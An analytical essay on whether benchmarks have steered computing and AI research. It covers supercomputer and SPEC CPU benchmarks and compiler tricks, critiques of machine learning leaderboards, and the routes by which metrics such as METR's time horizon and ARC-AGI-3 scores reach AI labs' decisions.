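| Fugaku, Japan | 442 (9th) | 16.0 (3rd) | 3.6% |

Sparse problems are slow on every machine, so a low percentage is not in itself a sign of bad design. Differences between machines are more informative. Fugaku has a fifth of LineShine's HPL speed but almost three quarters of its HPCG speed, so a more balanced machine was evidently possible, and at least one national laboratory wanted one. Sandia National Laboratories' *Supercomputing under a new lens* reported that its Trinity machine ranked seventh on LINPACK but third on HPCG, which better reflected its designers' choices.

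The low shares on most of the newer machines fit Dongarra and Heroux's prediction, but HPL may not be the cause. Chip makers can usually add arithmetic more cheaply than faster memory, and demand from AI developers also encourages them to add arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU only supercomputer* (2026) reports that LineShine, which has no graphics processors, came only fourth on a third benchmark that uses the less precise arithmetic common in AI training, with 7.9 exaflops to El Capitan's 16.7. A laboratory might have bought a machine like El Capitan for its speed at AI work, regardless of its TOP500 rank.

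Sandia LabNews' *Benchmark developed by Mike Heroux gains adherents* reported that HPCG entries rose from 15 to more than 60 in 18 months. But Dongarra and Heroux never wanted to abolish HPL, which they valued for its long record and public appeal. The TOP500 still ranks machines by HPL, with HPCG as an additional column. The rankings alone don't show whether any designer has changed a machine because of HPCG.

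### What fair comparison may have achieved

Benchmarks may also have sped up progress across the whole industry. David Patterson argues that a field with good benchmarks settles its debates and makes rapid progress. In the mid-1980s, annual growth in computer performance rose from about 25% to 50%. Patterson credits this partly to the ability to compare competing designs fairly and partly to Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip.

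If sustained for a decade, growth of 25% a year raises performance ninefold, and growth of 50% raises it almost 58-fold. Even if fair comparison caused only a small part of the change, its benefit could have far outweighed the effort that companies wasted on Dhrystone. Patterson's explanation is plausible because engineers who can measure whether an idea works can drop bad ideas sooner, and customers who can compare machines can reward the better ones. *Benefits and Liabilities*, a slide from the Transaction Processing Performance Council, which runs database benchmarks, also credits good benchmarks with setting the performance agenda and giving managers a goal they can understand. But it warns of benchmark wars in which companies spend more on advertising than on development.

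It is unclear how much benchmarks contributed to the acceleration, but SPEC can't have started it, because its first suite appeared in October 1989, several years after growth sped up. Mashey dates the wide use of much better compilers to the mid-1980s too, and those would have raised performance under any metric. Church and Alonso report that SPEC ratios have grown by a factor of 50,000 in 40 years, an average of 31% a year. Growth must therefore have fallen well below 50% a year for long periods, although SPEC kept publishing comparable scores throughout. Fair comparison might help an industry use the technical opportunities it has, but it evidently can't create new ones when those run out.

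Patterson's argument is also compatible with steering, because if benchmarks speed up progress by giving engineers a common goal, the choice of goal matters more. Patterson criticised SPEC for relying on old programs in C and C++ when only about a quarter of new programs used those languages. He made this criticism while introducing a study of eight Intel processors and 61 programs, which found that performance on these traditional programs did not predict performance on other kinds. Kariofillis, Liu and Enright Jerger (2024) argue in *Ethical Considerations of Benchmarking* that standard tests of supercomputers favour the needs of engineers and may neglect those of other fields, but they give no example of a machine whose design changed for this reason.

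### How well the repairs worked

SPEC has tried to repair its benchmarks since the early 1990s. In its 1992 suites, it responded to the problems with matrix300 by dropping the program and moving the input data for all programs into separate files. Matrix300's data had been written into its code, so a clever compiler could have done most of the computation in advance. The number of programs doubled from 10 to 20, with 14 in a floating-point suite and 6 in an integer suite.

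Case reports that one IBM workstation's floating-point score was 40% lower on the new suite than on the old one, while a Sun workstation's was only 17% lower. The old score combined six programs, so a ninefold gain on matrix300 would have raised it by 44%, and losing that gain would have cut it by 31%. Most of IBM's drop could therefore have come from this one program. Many vendors kept quoting their 1989 scores because they were higher, so publishing a better metric was not enough to end the use of the old one.

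Splitting the suite also had a drawback. The integer score covered only six programs, so a large gain on one of them had more effect. A fivefold gain on one program would now raise the floating-point score by only 12%, but the integer score by 31%. The eqntott optimisation benefited from this. Its threefold gain raised the integer score by 20%, but would have raised a combined score for all 20 programs by less than 6%.

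Companies also found other weaknesses. One of the new integer programs was a spreadsheet that displayed its results through a standard library of screen routines. The benchmark sent this output to a file, so a company could raise its score by tuning the routines. SPEC responded in September 1994 by approving a common version of them. It also introduced baseline rules to limit the use of exotic compiler technology in a test meant to be general. Such rules can restrict the settings a company chooses for each program, but they are less effective against a targeted trick that a compiler applies by default.

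Another safeguard was to publish the result for every program alongside the overall score. Readers could then spot a result that was far out of line, or look only at the programs most like their own. Mashey considered this openness one of the main purposes of SPEC. In 1996 he complained when he heard that Sun was giving customers scores under confidentiality agreements, which kept competitors from examining them. Such scrutiny works, and Mashey credits people at Motorola and IBM, which competed with Intel, with discovering the Intel error in eqntott. But publishing individual results helps only buyers who look beyond the overall score. Church and Alonso recount that SPEC originally proposed two numbers, and that even this was too complicated for customers, who wanted one.

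Replacing the benchmark programs regularly is probably the most effective fix, because tricks that work only on the old programs become useless. SPEC replaced its 1989 suite in 1992 and the 1992 suite in 1995. When someone at the 1992 announcement complained that they had only just got used to the old suite, a SPEC member replied that changing benchmarks every few years was a good way to stay ahead of the tuning.

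But suitable new programs are hard to find. They have to run on many kinds of computer, resemble real work, be free to distribute and produce output that a program can check. One otherwise excellent candidate, which laid out the components of a chip, gave two or three different answers on about ten systems. All the answers were good, but SPEC's engineers could not make them consistent, so they had to leave the program out. This biases the benchmark towards checkable work, and METR's time horizon has the same bias. Experts also make mistakes about what is representative. The founders of SPEC all agreed that a circuit simulator called SPICE was an ideal floating-point test, but the input they chose turned out to use almost no floating-point arithmetic.

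The intervals between suites have since grown. SPEC released suites in 2006, 2017 and 2026. Compiler writers have plenty of time to study a suite that stays in use for a decade. Kariofillis and colleagues note that the 2017 suite has twice as much code as the 2006 one and takes so long that running all of it is often impractical.

In early 2024, SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler had used advance knowledge of one program's code and data to apply an optimisation with "narrow applicability". The program, xalancbmk, converts documents from one format to another. Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* reported that more than 2,600 published results now carry a warning, and that SPEC will not publish new results that use the optimisation. This belongs at step 5 or 6 on Mashey's scale.

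ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared two servers. The server with newer chips and the corrected compiler was faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on xalancbmk. ServeTheHome estimates that the trick had raised Intel's overall scores by a single-digit percentage. The overall score is a geometric mean of the ten results, so even a 5% gain requires a 63% speedup if only one program improves. The inflation was still smaller than in the cases of matrix300 and eqntott, which is some evidence that SPEC's rules and competitors' scrutiny had limited it. However, SPEC's warnings came too late for many customers, because Intel had already removed the optimisation and launched its next generation of chips by the time SPEC added them.

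SPEC can only repair its own benchmarks, so flawed ones from elsewhere can stay in use. Textbooks have criticised Dhrystone since 1990, and Mashey's generation of engineers founded SPEC to replace it. But Church and Alonso quote a 2012 textbook that still calls Dhrystone the most widely quoted benchmark for embedded processors, the chips inside products such as cars and appliances.

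## Have benchmarks narrowed the methods that machine learning researchers pursue?

A computer maker with a mediocre SPEC score could still compete on price, but machine learning researchers have fewer ways to make up for a poor score, because leading journals and conferences came to expect new methods to beat the best published result. If benchmarks narrow research anywhere, the effect should be visible in machine learning.

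### The shared-task method

In 1985, Allen Sears managed speech recognition research at DARPA, the US military's research agency. His budget was small, and the field was known for broken promises. Sears proposed a contest, as Koch and Peterson (2024) recount in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. Every team would work on the same task, DARPA would score their programs on recordings the teams had not seen, and the winner would get the grant. All teams would have to share their methods.

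The first contest, in 1987, had two entries. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system based on hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a statistical model of a kind that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". BBN won narrowly, and its approach won decisively the next year. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the 1987 result helped start a long slump in AI funding. But Koch and Peterson, who interviewed people involved, say DARPA turned to benchmarks because of the slump.

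This shared-task method, formally the Common Task Framework, has four parts, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*: a prediction problem, a dataset split into training and test examples, a scoring rule and a public leaderboard. The score is the average error on the n test examples:

error = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here f(x) is the model's answer to example x, y is the right answer, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between them. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of wrong answers. The split matters because a program could memorise the training examples and learn nothing else. If the test examples are a large random sample and did not influence the model, the score is a good estimate of its error on new examples from the same source. With 10,000 examples and a 10% error rate, the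 standard error is 0.3 percentage points. But the score alone doesn't establish progress on image recognition in general, because other images may differ from those in the test.

### Did rewarding accuracy crowd out other methods?

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks first made machine learning productive and then narrowed it. In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers worked on several families of methods, including decision trees, support vector machines (which separate categories with the widest possible margin) and neural networks. Papers often included learning curves, which show how accuracy rises with the amount of training data. These graphs favored methods that needed little data, but tables of final scores later replaced most of them.

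An invented example shows what such a table hides. Each tenfold increase in data cuts method A's error by a fifth and method B's by half:

| Training examples | Error of method A | Error of method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 16% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 12.8% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 10.2% | 5% |

Suppose method A works better than method B when trained on 1,000 examples, but worse when trained on a million. A hospital with 1,000 labelled scans should use A, but a benchmark with a million examples would rank B first, so researchers who want to top the leaderboard would work on B.

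Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, improves with scale in this way. In 2012, a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest by more than ten percentage points. Its design was nearly the same as a 1989 network's, but it had 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 10,000, and its creators used graphics processors to train it on over a million labelled images. After that, Koch and Peterson argue, the safest career choice was to start from the leading deep learning model and improve it slightly. Companies had similar reasons to keep scaling up. An Apple scientist told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power guarantees some improvement, while an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable.

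They drew on 45 interviews, archives and a count of 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues. They searched the papers for keywords related to five approaches and estimated how quickly researchers published on each. The number of deep learning papers rose sharply from 2013, while the numbers for the other approaches stayed flat.

Flat publication counts are weaker evidence of crowding out than they may seem. If researchers publish 1,000 papers a year on older methods while the whole field grows from 2,000 papers to 10,000, the older methods' share falls from a half to a tenth, even though nobody has abandoned them. Koch and Peterson reasonably count this as a loss of relevance, but deep learning attracted most of the growth rather than displacing existing work.

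The same pattern would appear if researchers had switched to deep learning simply because it worked better. To separate the two explanations, Koch and Peterson would need a comparison, such as similar fields that adopted benchmarks at different times, and they don't have one. Benchmarks also coexisted with a variety of methods for 25 years, so benchmarks alone can't have caused the narrowing. Koch and Peterson give much of the credit to graphics processors, large datasets and technology companies' money. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, apparently a later version of their paper, describes a symbiosis in which benchmarks rewarded what deep learning did best, and deep learning's opacity made it harder to judge work in other ways. If each strengthened the other, counting papers can't show how much benchmarks contributed.

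Benchmarks have also helped unpopular methods win, as DARPA's contest did for statistical speech recognition and ImageNet did for neural networks. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls the stigma around deep learning and says that without such benchmarks the field might have taken many more years to accept it. So benchmarks probably made the field more open in 2012, even if they made it less open afterwards. Koch and Peterson argue more convincingly that researchers narrowed their criteria, giving up data efficiency and explainability for accuracy, than that benchmarks led them to a worse way of achieving it.

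### The hardware lottery and the benchmark lottery

Hardware is another explanation for neural networks' long neglect and sudden success. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Most of deep learning's components existed by 1989, but researchers did not widely accept deep learning until the 2010s. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, which the ordinary processors of the time did badly because they handled instructions one by one and kept waiting for memory. Graphics processors, built for video games, do many simple calculations at once. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two cores and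 four graphics processors.

Software also mattered. Until the mid-1990s, the main programming languages for AI were LISP and Prolog, which were convenient for logical rules but awkward for neural networks.

Hooker worries that specialised chips now favour neural networks in the same way. Capsule networks, an image recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips tuned for matrix multiplication. A new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, so an untested idea is unlikely to get its own. Capsule networks might not have succeeded on other hardware, and Hooker acknowledges that this is hard to know.

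Later papers have mostly extended the argument instead of testing it. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can influence hardware too, for instance by writing software that creates a market for new designs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies Hooker's warning to chips optimised for the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. Such chips could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion. In 2020, Hooker also questioned whether making networks ever larger was sustainable. Progress since then makes it much less likely that hardware had led the field into a dead end, though a better route could still exist.

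Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Benchmark Lottery* that the choice of test tasks can also affect which method wins. They took the scores of 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a popular test of language understanding, and ranked the models by their average score on every possible set of four tasks. The 70 sets produced six different winners, and nearly 60 of the sets gave different lists of the top three.

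Only six models won, whereas about 40 of the 55 would have won at least once if each selection had picked its winner at random. But overlap between the selections would also make winners repeat. Many of the models were Transformer variants, so the leaders may have been close in quality. The result is good evidence that a benchmark can't reliably pick the best of several good models, but not that a poor method can come first.

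Dehghani and colleagues' example of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, is more relevant to whether benchmarks narrow methods. Seven of its eight tasks require a model to relate two or more pieces of text, which suits Transformers because they can compare every word in one piece with every word in another. All the papers they checked on improving pretrained language models, each with more than 500 citations, used GLUE. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that other, equally practical tasks might have encouraged work on convolutional networks, which process text through small sliding windows. This is conjecture, but researchers could test it.

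Later work has confirmed that rankings depend on which tasks are used and has found ways to limit the problem. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compared rankings on small sets of tasks with rankings on full benchmarks, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Random sets had fairly high correlations on average, but the lowest was −0.19, which means that set's ranking was slightly closer to the reverse of the full benchmark's order. With tasks of medium difficulty, the correlation never fell below 0.56. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) also looks for small collections of datasets that preserve a larger collection's ranking. Neither approach can show whether the full benchmark contained the right tasks.

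### Ideas whose value appears later

A benchmark can rank today's methods correctly and still lead researchers to drop one that would later have outperformed the others. In the invented table, method B makes twice as many errors as A with 1,000 training examples. Researchers with only small datasets would have good reason to abandon B, and might never find out how well it performs with a million examples.

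Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) call this loss an "exaptation tax" in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*. In biology, an exaptation is a trait that evolved for one function and later served another, such as the jaw bones that became part of the mammalian ear. Research ideas can be reused in the same way, but only if somebody keeps working on them. A promising new idea can also look worse than it is because it is compared with methods that researchers have tuned for years.

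Their cases include the LSTM, a neural network with a form of memory, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997. It attracted few citations while the field favoured support vector machines, but later powered voice assistants. Researchers also tried neural networks for translation in the 1990s, yet statistical methods dominated until the mid-2010s.

All of these ideas survived, so they are evidence of delay, not permanent loss. The delay also had other causes, since neural networks were hard to train on the computers of the time. Another of their examples is evidence against narrowing. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network creates images and another tries to spot the fakes, did not claim better results than existing methods. One reviewer doubted that the paper was strong enough, but the conference accepted it.

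Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the lost innovations. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will matter. The comparison justifies devoting some resources to research diversity, but it doesn't indicate how much. The researchers also cite evidence that the range of topics in AI research has stopped growing, and acknowledge that computing costs, industrial funding and agreement on effective methods contribute to this.

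Their argument is more persuasive for goals that nobody knows how to define. Researchers can agree on whether a photograph contains a bird, but not on what makes a model interpretable or aligned with human values. An early benchmark could turn one poor definition into the standard. Measuring uplift carries a similar risk, because METR got quite different survey answers when it asked about speed than when it asked about value.

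### Who gets to set the standard

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, are concerned with who decides what counts as progress. They use the philosopher Iris Marion Young's theory of oppression, and argue that benchmarking involves four of the forms Young described:

| Form of oppression | How Branford and Kraft apply it to benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | Many researchers work to raise scores, but rich labs get most of the benefit |
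| Marginalisation | People without much computing power, or who work on less widely used languages, get little recognition |
| Powerlessness | Skilled researchers compete under rules they can't change |
| Cultural imperialism | One group's idea of a good answer passes for a neutral standard |

They call the result an avoidable structural injustice. Most of the people involved mean well, but the most powerful labs could change the system and do not.

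There is good evidence that the power to set standards is concentrated. In AIhub's interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), the sociologist Bernard Koch discussed research that found about 12 institutions had created the datasets behind at least half of all dataset use. Branford and Kraft add that OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and that the funding became public only when OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The choice of benchmark increasingly has legal consequences too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

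But Branford and Kraft don't estimate how much research would have gone elsewhere under different benchmarks. They reject the objection that cutting-edge research is simply expensive, arguing that it seems so only because benchmarks define progress narrowly. Their argument is hasty, since large models would cost a lot to train even without published leaderboards.

Labs can also choose which benchmarks to highlight after they have built a model. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, conclude that the benchmarks developers highlight serve more as flexible marketing material than as standard measurements. When a lab builds the model it wants and then picks flattering scores, those benchmarks have little influence on what it builds.

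### Hardt's defence

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts the critics' main complaints but argues that they don't explain why benchmarks have succeeded. According to statistical theory, test data should be locked away. Researchers instead put it online and competed on the same examples for years, which should have produced models that fit the quirks of the test and did badly elsewhere.

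According to Hardt, models' scores often failed to carry over to new data, but their rankings held up. If three models score 90%, 85% and 80% on one dataset and 78%, 71% and 65% on another, a researcher would still choose the same model. Rankings on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, largely match those on ImageNet, and ImageNet's rankings carry over to many other datasets. In the most demanding test, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material that resembled ImageNet as little as possible except in size. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

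The stable rankings on ImageNot seem to conflict with the benchmark lottery. Dehghani and colleagues also tested 32 image models on 19 tasks, and the ranking on a single task had an average Kendall correlation of about 0.60 with the overall ranking, which means about 80% of pairs of models were in the same order. On some tasks the correlation was negative. The results probably differ because their tasks varied much more, from naming flowers to counting objects and judging distances, while ImageNot still involved classifying images. Rankings seem to change less with new data than with a new kind of task. Stable rankings on autonomous tasks would therefore be weak evidence about which model helps people most.

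Hardt's evidence strongly counters the charge that the wrong networks won on ImageNet. But it can't resolve the concerns of Koch and Peterson or Lotfi and colleagues about methods that nobody developed far enough to compete, or about qualities other than accuracy.

Hardt also thinks large language models have undermined what made benchmarks work. Developers train them on much of the internet, so outsiders don't know how much material like the test each model was trained on. A worse model can rank first because its developer prepared it better. Hardt proposes giving every model the same additional training on the task before testing it.

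Benchmarks now also combine many tasks into one ranking, which creates the same difficulties as combining votes in an election. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average place on three tasks. Model X beats model Y on two tasks and loses on the third, so X leads with an average place of 1.33 to Y's 1.67. Then two weak models enter, finishing behind both X and Y on the first two tasks but between Y and X on the third. X's average place falls to 2 while Y's stays at 1.67, so Y now leads although neither model has changed. Averaging scores instead of places avoids this, but gives more weight to tasks on which scores differ widely. Hardt reports that more varied tasks necessarily make a ranking more sensitive to such irrelevant changes.

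Models are becoming better than the people who judge them, which Hardt considers an existential problem. Other models could judge instead, but they favour their own answers. Researchers can correct for this bias with a sample of human judgments. But when the tested model is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgments would. By October 2026, Quanta Magazine was describing Hardt's view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

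### How to recognise a good method lost to a benchmark

A convincing example of benchmarks narrowing research would be a method that researchers dropped because of its benchmark scores and that later proved better at something people wanted. Researchers would also need to have been able to develop it with the chips and data of the time. Reviews and funding decisions could show why they dropped it.

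Neural networks meet only part of this standard. According to Koch and Peterson, researchers showed in 2007 that graphics processors could greatly speed up neural network training. ImageNet appeared in 2009. Before then, better scoring rules could not have supplied the missing computing power and data. Benchmarks might therefore explain a few years of delay before AlexNet, but probably not the decades that Hooker describes.

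Researchers could look for neglected methods by comparing them with the current favourite on equal terms. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which could serve as a model, compares training algorithms on fixed hardware across tasks from speech recognition to medical imaging. It varies the tasks at random to imitate new problems and accounts for how much tuning each algorithm needs. A similar benchmark for whole methods could tune a neglected one as much as its rival and plot learning curves instead of reporting one final score. It would have to use several kinds of chip, because a single kind could reproduce the hardware lottery.

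Conferences could also produce direct evidence. Lotfi and colleagues propose choosing partly at random among papers of nearly equal merit, to protect unusual ideas. If conferences recorded each draw, researchers could check years later whether accepted papers with unimpressive benchmark scores had led to more useful work than similar papers that lost the draw. That would measure how much rejection hinders unusual ideas, which researchers cannot learn from the history of ideas that eventually succeeded.

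## By what routes do metrics reach a lab's decisions?

The best evidence that a metric influenced a lab would be a planning document, or an account by someone involved, showing that the lab chose one project over another because of a score. Labs keep almost all such documents private, but they do publish launch posts, safety assessments and some of their goals, and a few investors have explained what they look for in AI companies. This material suggests five routes by which a metric could reach a decision: training, product launches, money, company goals and safety rules. In each case, the lab may have had commercial or scientific reasons to make the same decision anyway.

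### Training on what is easy to score

METR points out in its January note that anything a program can grade can also become a reinforcement learning task. A lab that wants a higher score can therefore write thousands of similar tasks and train on those, without using the benchmark's own questions.

Such training works best on tasks that are just within the model's reach. In a common version of the method, the model attempts each task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that did better than the group's average. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. When a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is only 8%. At a 10% success rate, the chance is 57%. METR writes that benchmark developers mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. A new autonomy benchmark is therefore also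 a rough list of tasks that labs will soon be able to train for.

Uplift is much more expensive to use in this way. Training takes many rounds. Suppose one round involves 1,000 tasks with eight attempts at each. A program can check all 8,000 attempts cheaply. If a person spent ten minutes working with each attempt to find out how much it helped, the round would take 1,333 hours and cost about $67,000 at the $50 an hour that METR paid in its second trial.

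The public evidence that benchmarks influence training is indirect. OpenAI says it gave GPT-6 Astra targeted training for professional environments, and its launch post includes several benchmarks of professional work. But OpenAI may have trained for this work because businesses pay for it, then chosen benchmarks that demonstrate the result. OpenAI also says it trained Astra to include only relevant context in documents, which saves readers time. A simple pass-or-fail check would measure this skill poorly, so ease of scoring doesn't determine everything a lab trains for.

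Labs would prefer checkable tasks even if nobody had ever published a benchmark, so ease of grading alone could tilt them towards autonomy. Isolating the effect of a metric would require comparing two kinds of task that are equally easy to check and equally valuable to customers, only one of which counts towards a famous score, to see whether labs use more training compute on that one. This requires figures on training compute by type of task. OpenAI's September report on research acceleration breaks down its reinforcement learning compute by model, which doesn't answer the question. Anthropic showed METR its training compute in each domain, but those figures aren't public.

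### What a launch post measures

Most people first see a new model's scores in its launch post, and the teams that build the model presumably know which scores will matter there. OpenAI's post for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, has 40 rows of results. They can be sorted by what the model has to do. "Autonomous work" here means work with several steps, usually done with tools, as opposed to answering a question or interpreting material that the tester supplies:

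| Kind of benchmark | Rows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous work | 19 | Operating a computer, fixing software, exploiting security flaws |
| Knowledge, reasoning or perception | 14 | Mathematics problems, science questions, reading sheet music |
| Mixture of both | 1 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
| Safety and honesty | 6 | Staying within the limits of a task |
| Uplift | 0 | None |

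Some of these classifications are debatable. One computer-aided design benchmark and three life-sciences benchmarks might belong with autonomous work, which would make the split 23 to 10. But none of the benchmarks could be reclassified as uplift, because none scores a person working with the model.

The count covers only OpenAI, and Google and Meta may choose differently. The available details for Anthropic look similar. The software company Vellum and Fame Systems' *Claude Fable 5.1 Tops the Benchmarks but Stays Expensive* (2026) together name five benchmarks from the launch of Claude Fable 5.1. They cover knowledge work, computer use, coding in a terminal, scientific workflows and office tasks that span several applications, and all five score work that the model does alone. OpenAI's newest launch has the same emphasis. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the models as a new standard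 for professional work, and most of the benchmarks in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) test multi-step professional, scientific or legal tasks.

Labs use anecdotes rather than scores to advertise how much their models help people. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says near the top that the model helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model had made a change across a 50-million-line codebase in a day, and that a team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand. The two-month figure is an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI, and the first METR trial gives reason to be careful with such estimates.

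OpenAI's post for GPT-6 Astra also describes improvements that should matter a lot to people working alongside the model. Earlier models sometimes treated a user's correction as a new goal and lost track of the original request, whereas Astra incorporates the correction and continues with the task. It asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, and works on other parts of the task while it waits. An executive at the trading firm Jane Street says Astra's code needs less reworking before it is ready for use. The table has no row for any of these improvements. OpenAI evidently made them without a headline metric to reward them, which counts against the strongest version of the steering claim. The post doesn't show whether OpenAI would have done more of this work if a prominent score had measured it.

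The large number of autonomy benchmarks also has an ordinary scientific explanation: the older knowledge tests no longer separate models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the six models in OpenAI's table score between 92.6% and 96%. On Terminal-Bench Science, the five listed scores range from 21.4% to 64.6%. R&D World reports that Anthropic considers GPQA Diamond saturated and plans to stop reporting it. Saturation explains why labs replaced knowledge tests with harder ones, but not why none of the replacements measures uplift. That is probably because uplift studies are expensive and slow.

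Three of the autonomy rows are OpenAI's own internal tests of design, data science and database migration. OpenAI presumably already wanted its models to be good at these tasks when it wrote the tests, so in such cases the goal probably came before the metric.

OpenAI also included unflattering scores. A Claude model scored higher than Astra on five of the 40 rows, including the Intelligence Index, where Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 and Astra scored 61.2. OpenAI may want to be open, or it may expect readers to notice if a well-known index is missing. If the second explanation is right, a sufficiently famous metric limits a lab's freedom to choose which benchmarks to report, and Baack and colleagues' description of benchmarks as flexible marketing material applies mainly to the less famous ones.

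### One benchmark, two set-ups

ARC-AGI-3 provides the best-documented example of a lab working to improve a score. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two set-ups for running the model. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

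In July 2026, OpenAI made the case for changing the set-up. It pointed out that ARC-AGI-3 deliberately used a generic harness, which was supposed to make comparisons fairer and weaknesses easier to see, while commercial developers tune their harnesses to each model. It reported that two settings had tripled its score. By the time GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize was testing with both set-ups:

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted set-up |
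|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

OpenAI and Anthropic can each truthfully report being ahead, because OpenAI's newest model leads by about two percentage points on the adapted set-up and Anthropic's leads by almost nine on the standard one. The adapted scores for the two newer models come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one figure for each model. Fable 5.2's figure is so far above its standard score that it must also reflect an adapted set-up. Mowshowitz (2026) gives the standard scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

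The set-up affected the score more than the model's reasoning effort did. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result with the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Sol had used the standard harness. TNW admits its own launch coverage did the same.

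This is direct evidence that OpenAI cared enough about the number to argue publicly over how to measure it, but much weaker evidence that the benchmark changed what OpenAI built. OpenAI says the two settings better match real-world performance and don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's data make that plausible. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, runs with the adapter were about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens. A customer whose agent works for hours would want those savings regardless of the benchmark.

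### Money

Some investors treat the time horizon as a guide to where AI is going. In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia named the performance of agents on long tasks as the one exponential curve to bet on. Extrapolating from METR's doubling time of about seven months, they estimated that agents would reliably complete tasks that take a human expert a day by 2028, tasks that take a year by 2034, and tasks that take a century by 2037. In the New York Times, Roose describes Wall Street investors using METR's metrics to follow the industry, and calls METR's chart an industrywide obsession.

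So far, betting on the curve has worked. The newest models have an 80% horizon of roughly seven to ten hours on METR's tasks. If an 80% success rate counts as reliable, they reached a full working day more than a year before Grady and Huang expected.

There is thus direct evidence that investors watch the metric, but their influence on the labs' research plans is inferred. A lab that needs tens of billions of dollars has an obvious reason to do well on a chart its backers follow. However, no lab has said publicly that it changed its research to do so, and the conversations in which that might have happened are private.

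When METR published the chart in March 2025, horizons had already been doubling about every seven months for six years, so the chart could not have caused that earlier growth. The metric could have contributed to the faster growth since then, but so could better training methods and larger budgets.

Revenue gives investors a simpler reason to back the same companies. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026 at the time of writing. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. An investor with these figures has little need for METR's chart. But total revenue doesn't show whether customers are paying for autonomy or uplift. A developer who supervises a coding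 agent closely and a company that runs the same agent overnight may pay the same price per token.

### OpenAI's automated researcher

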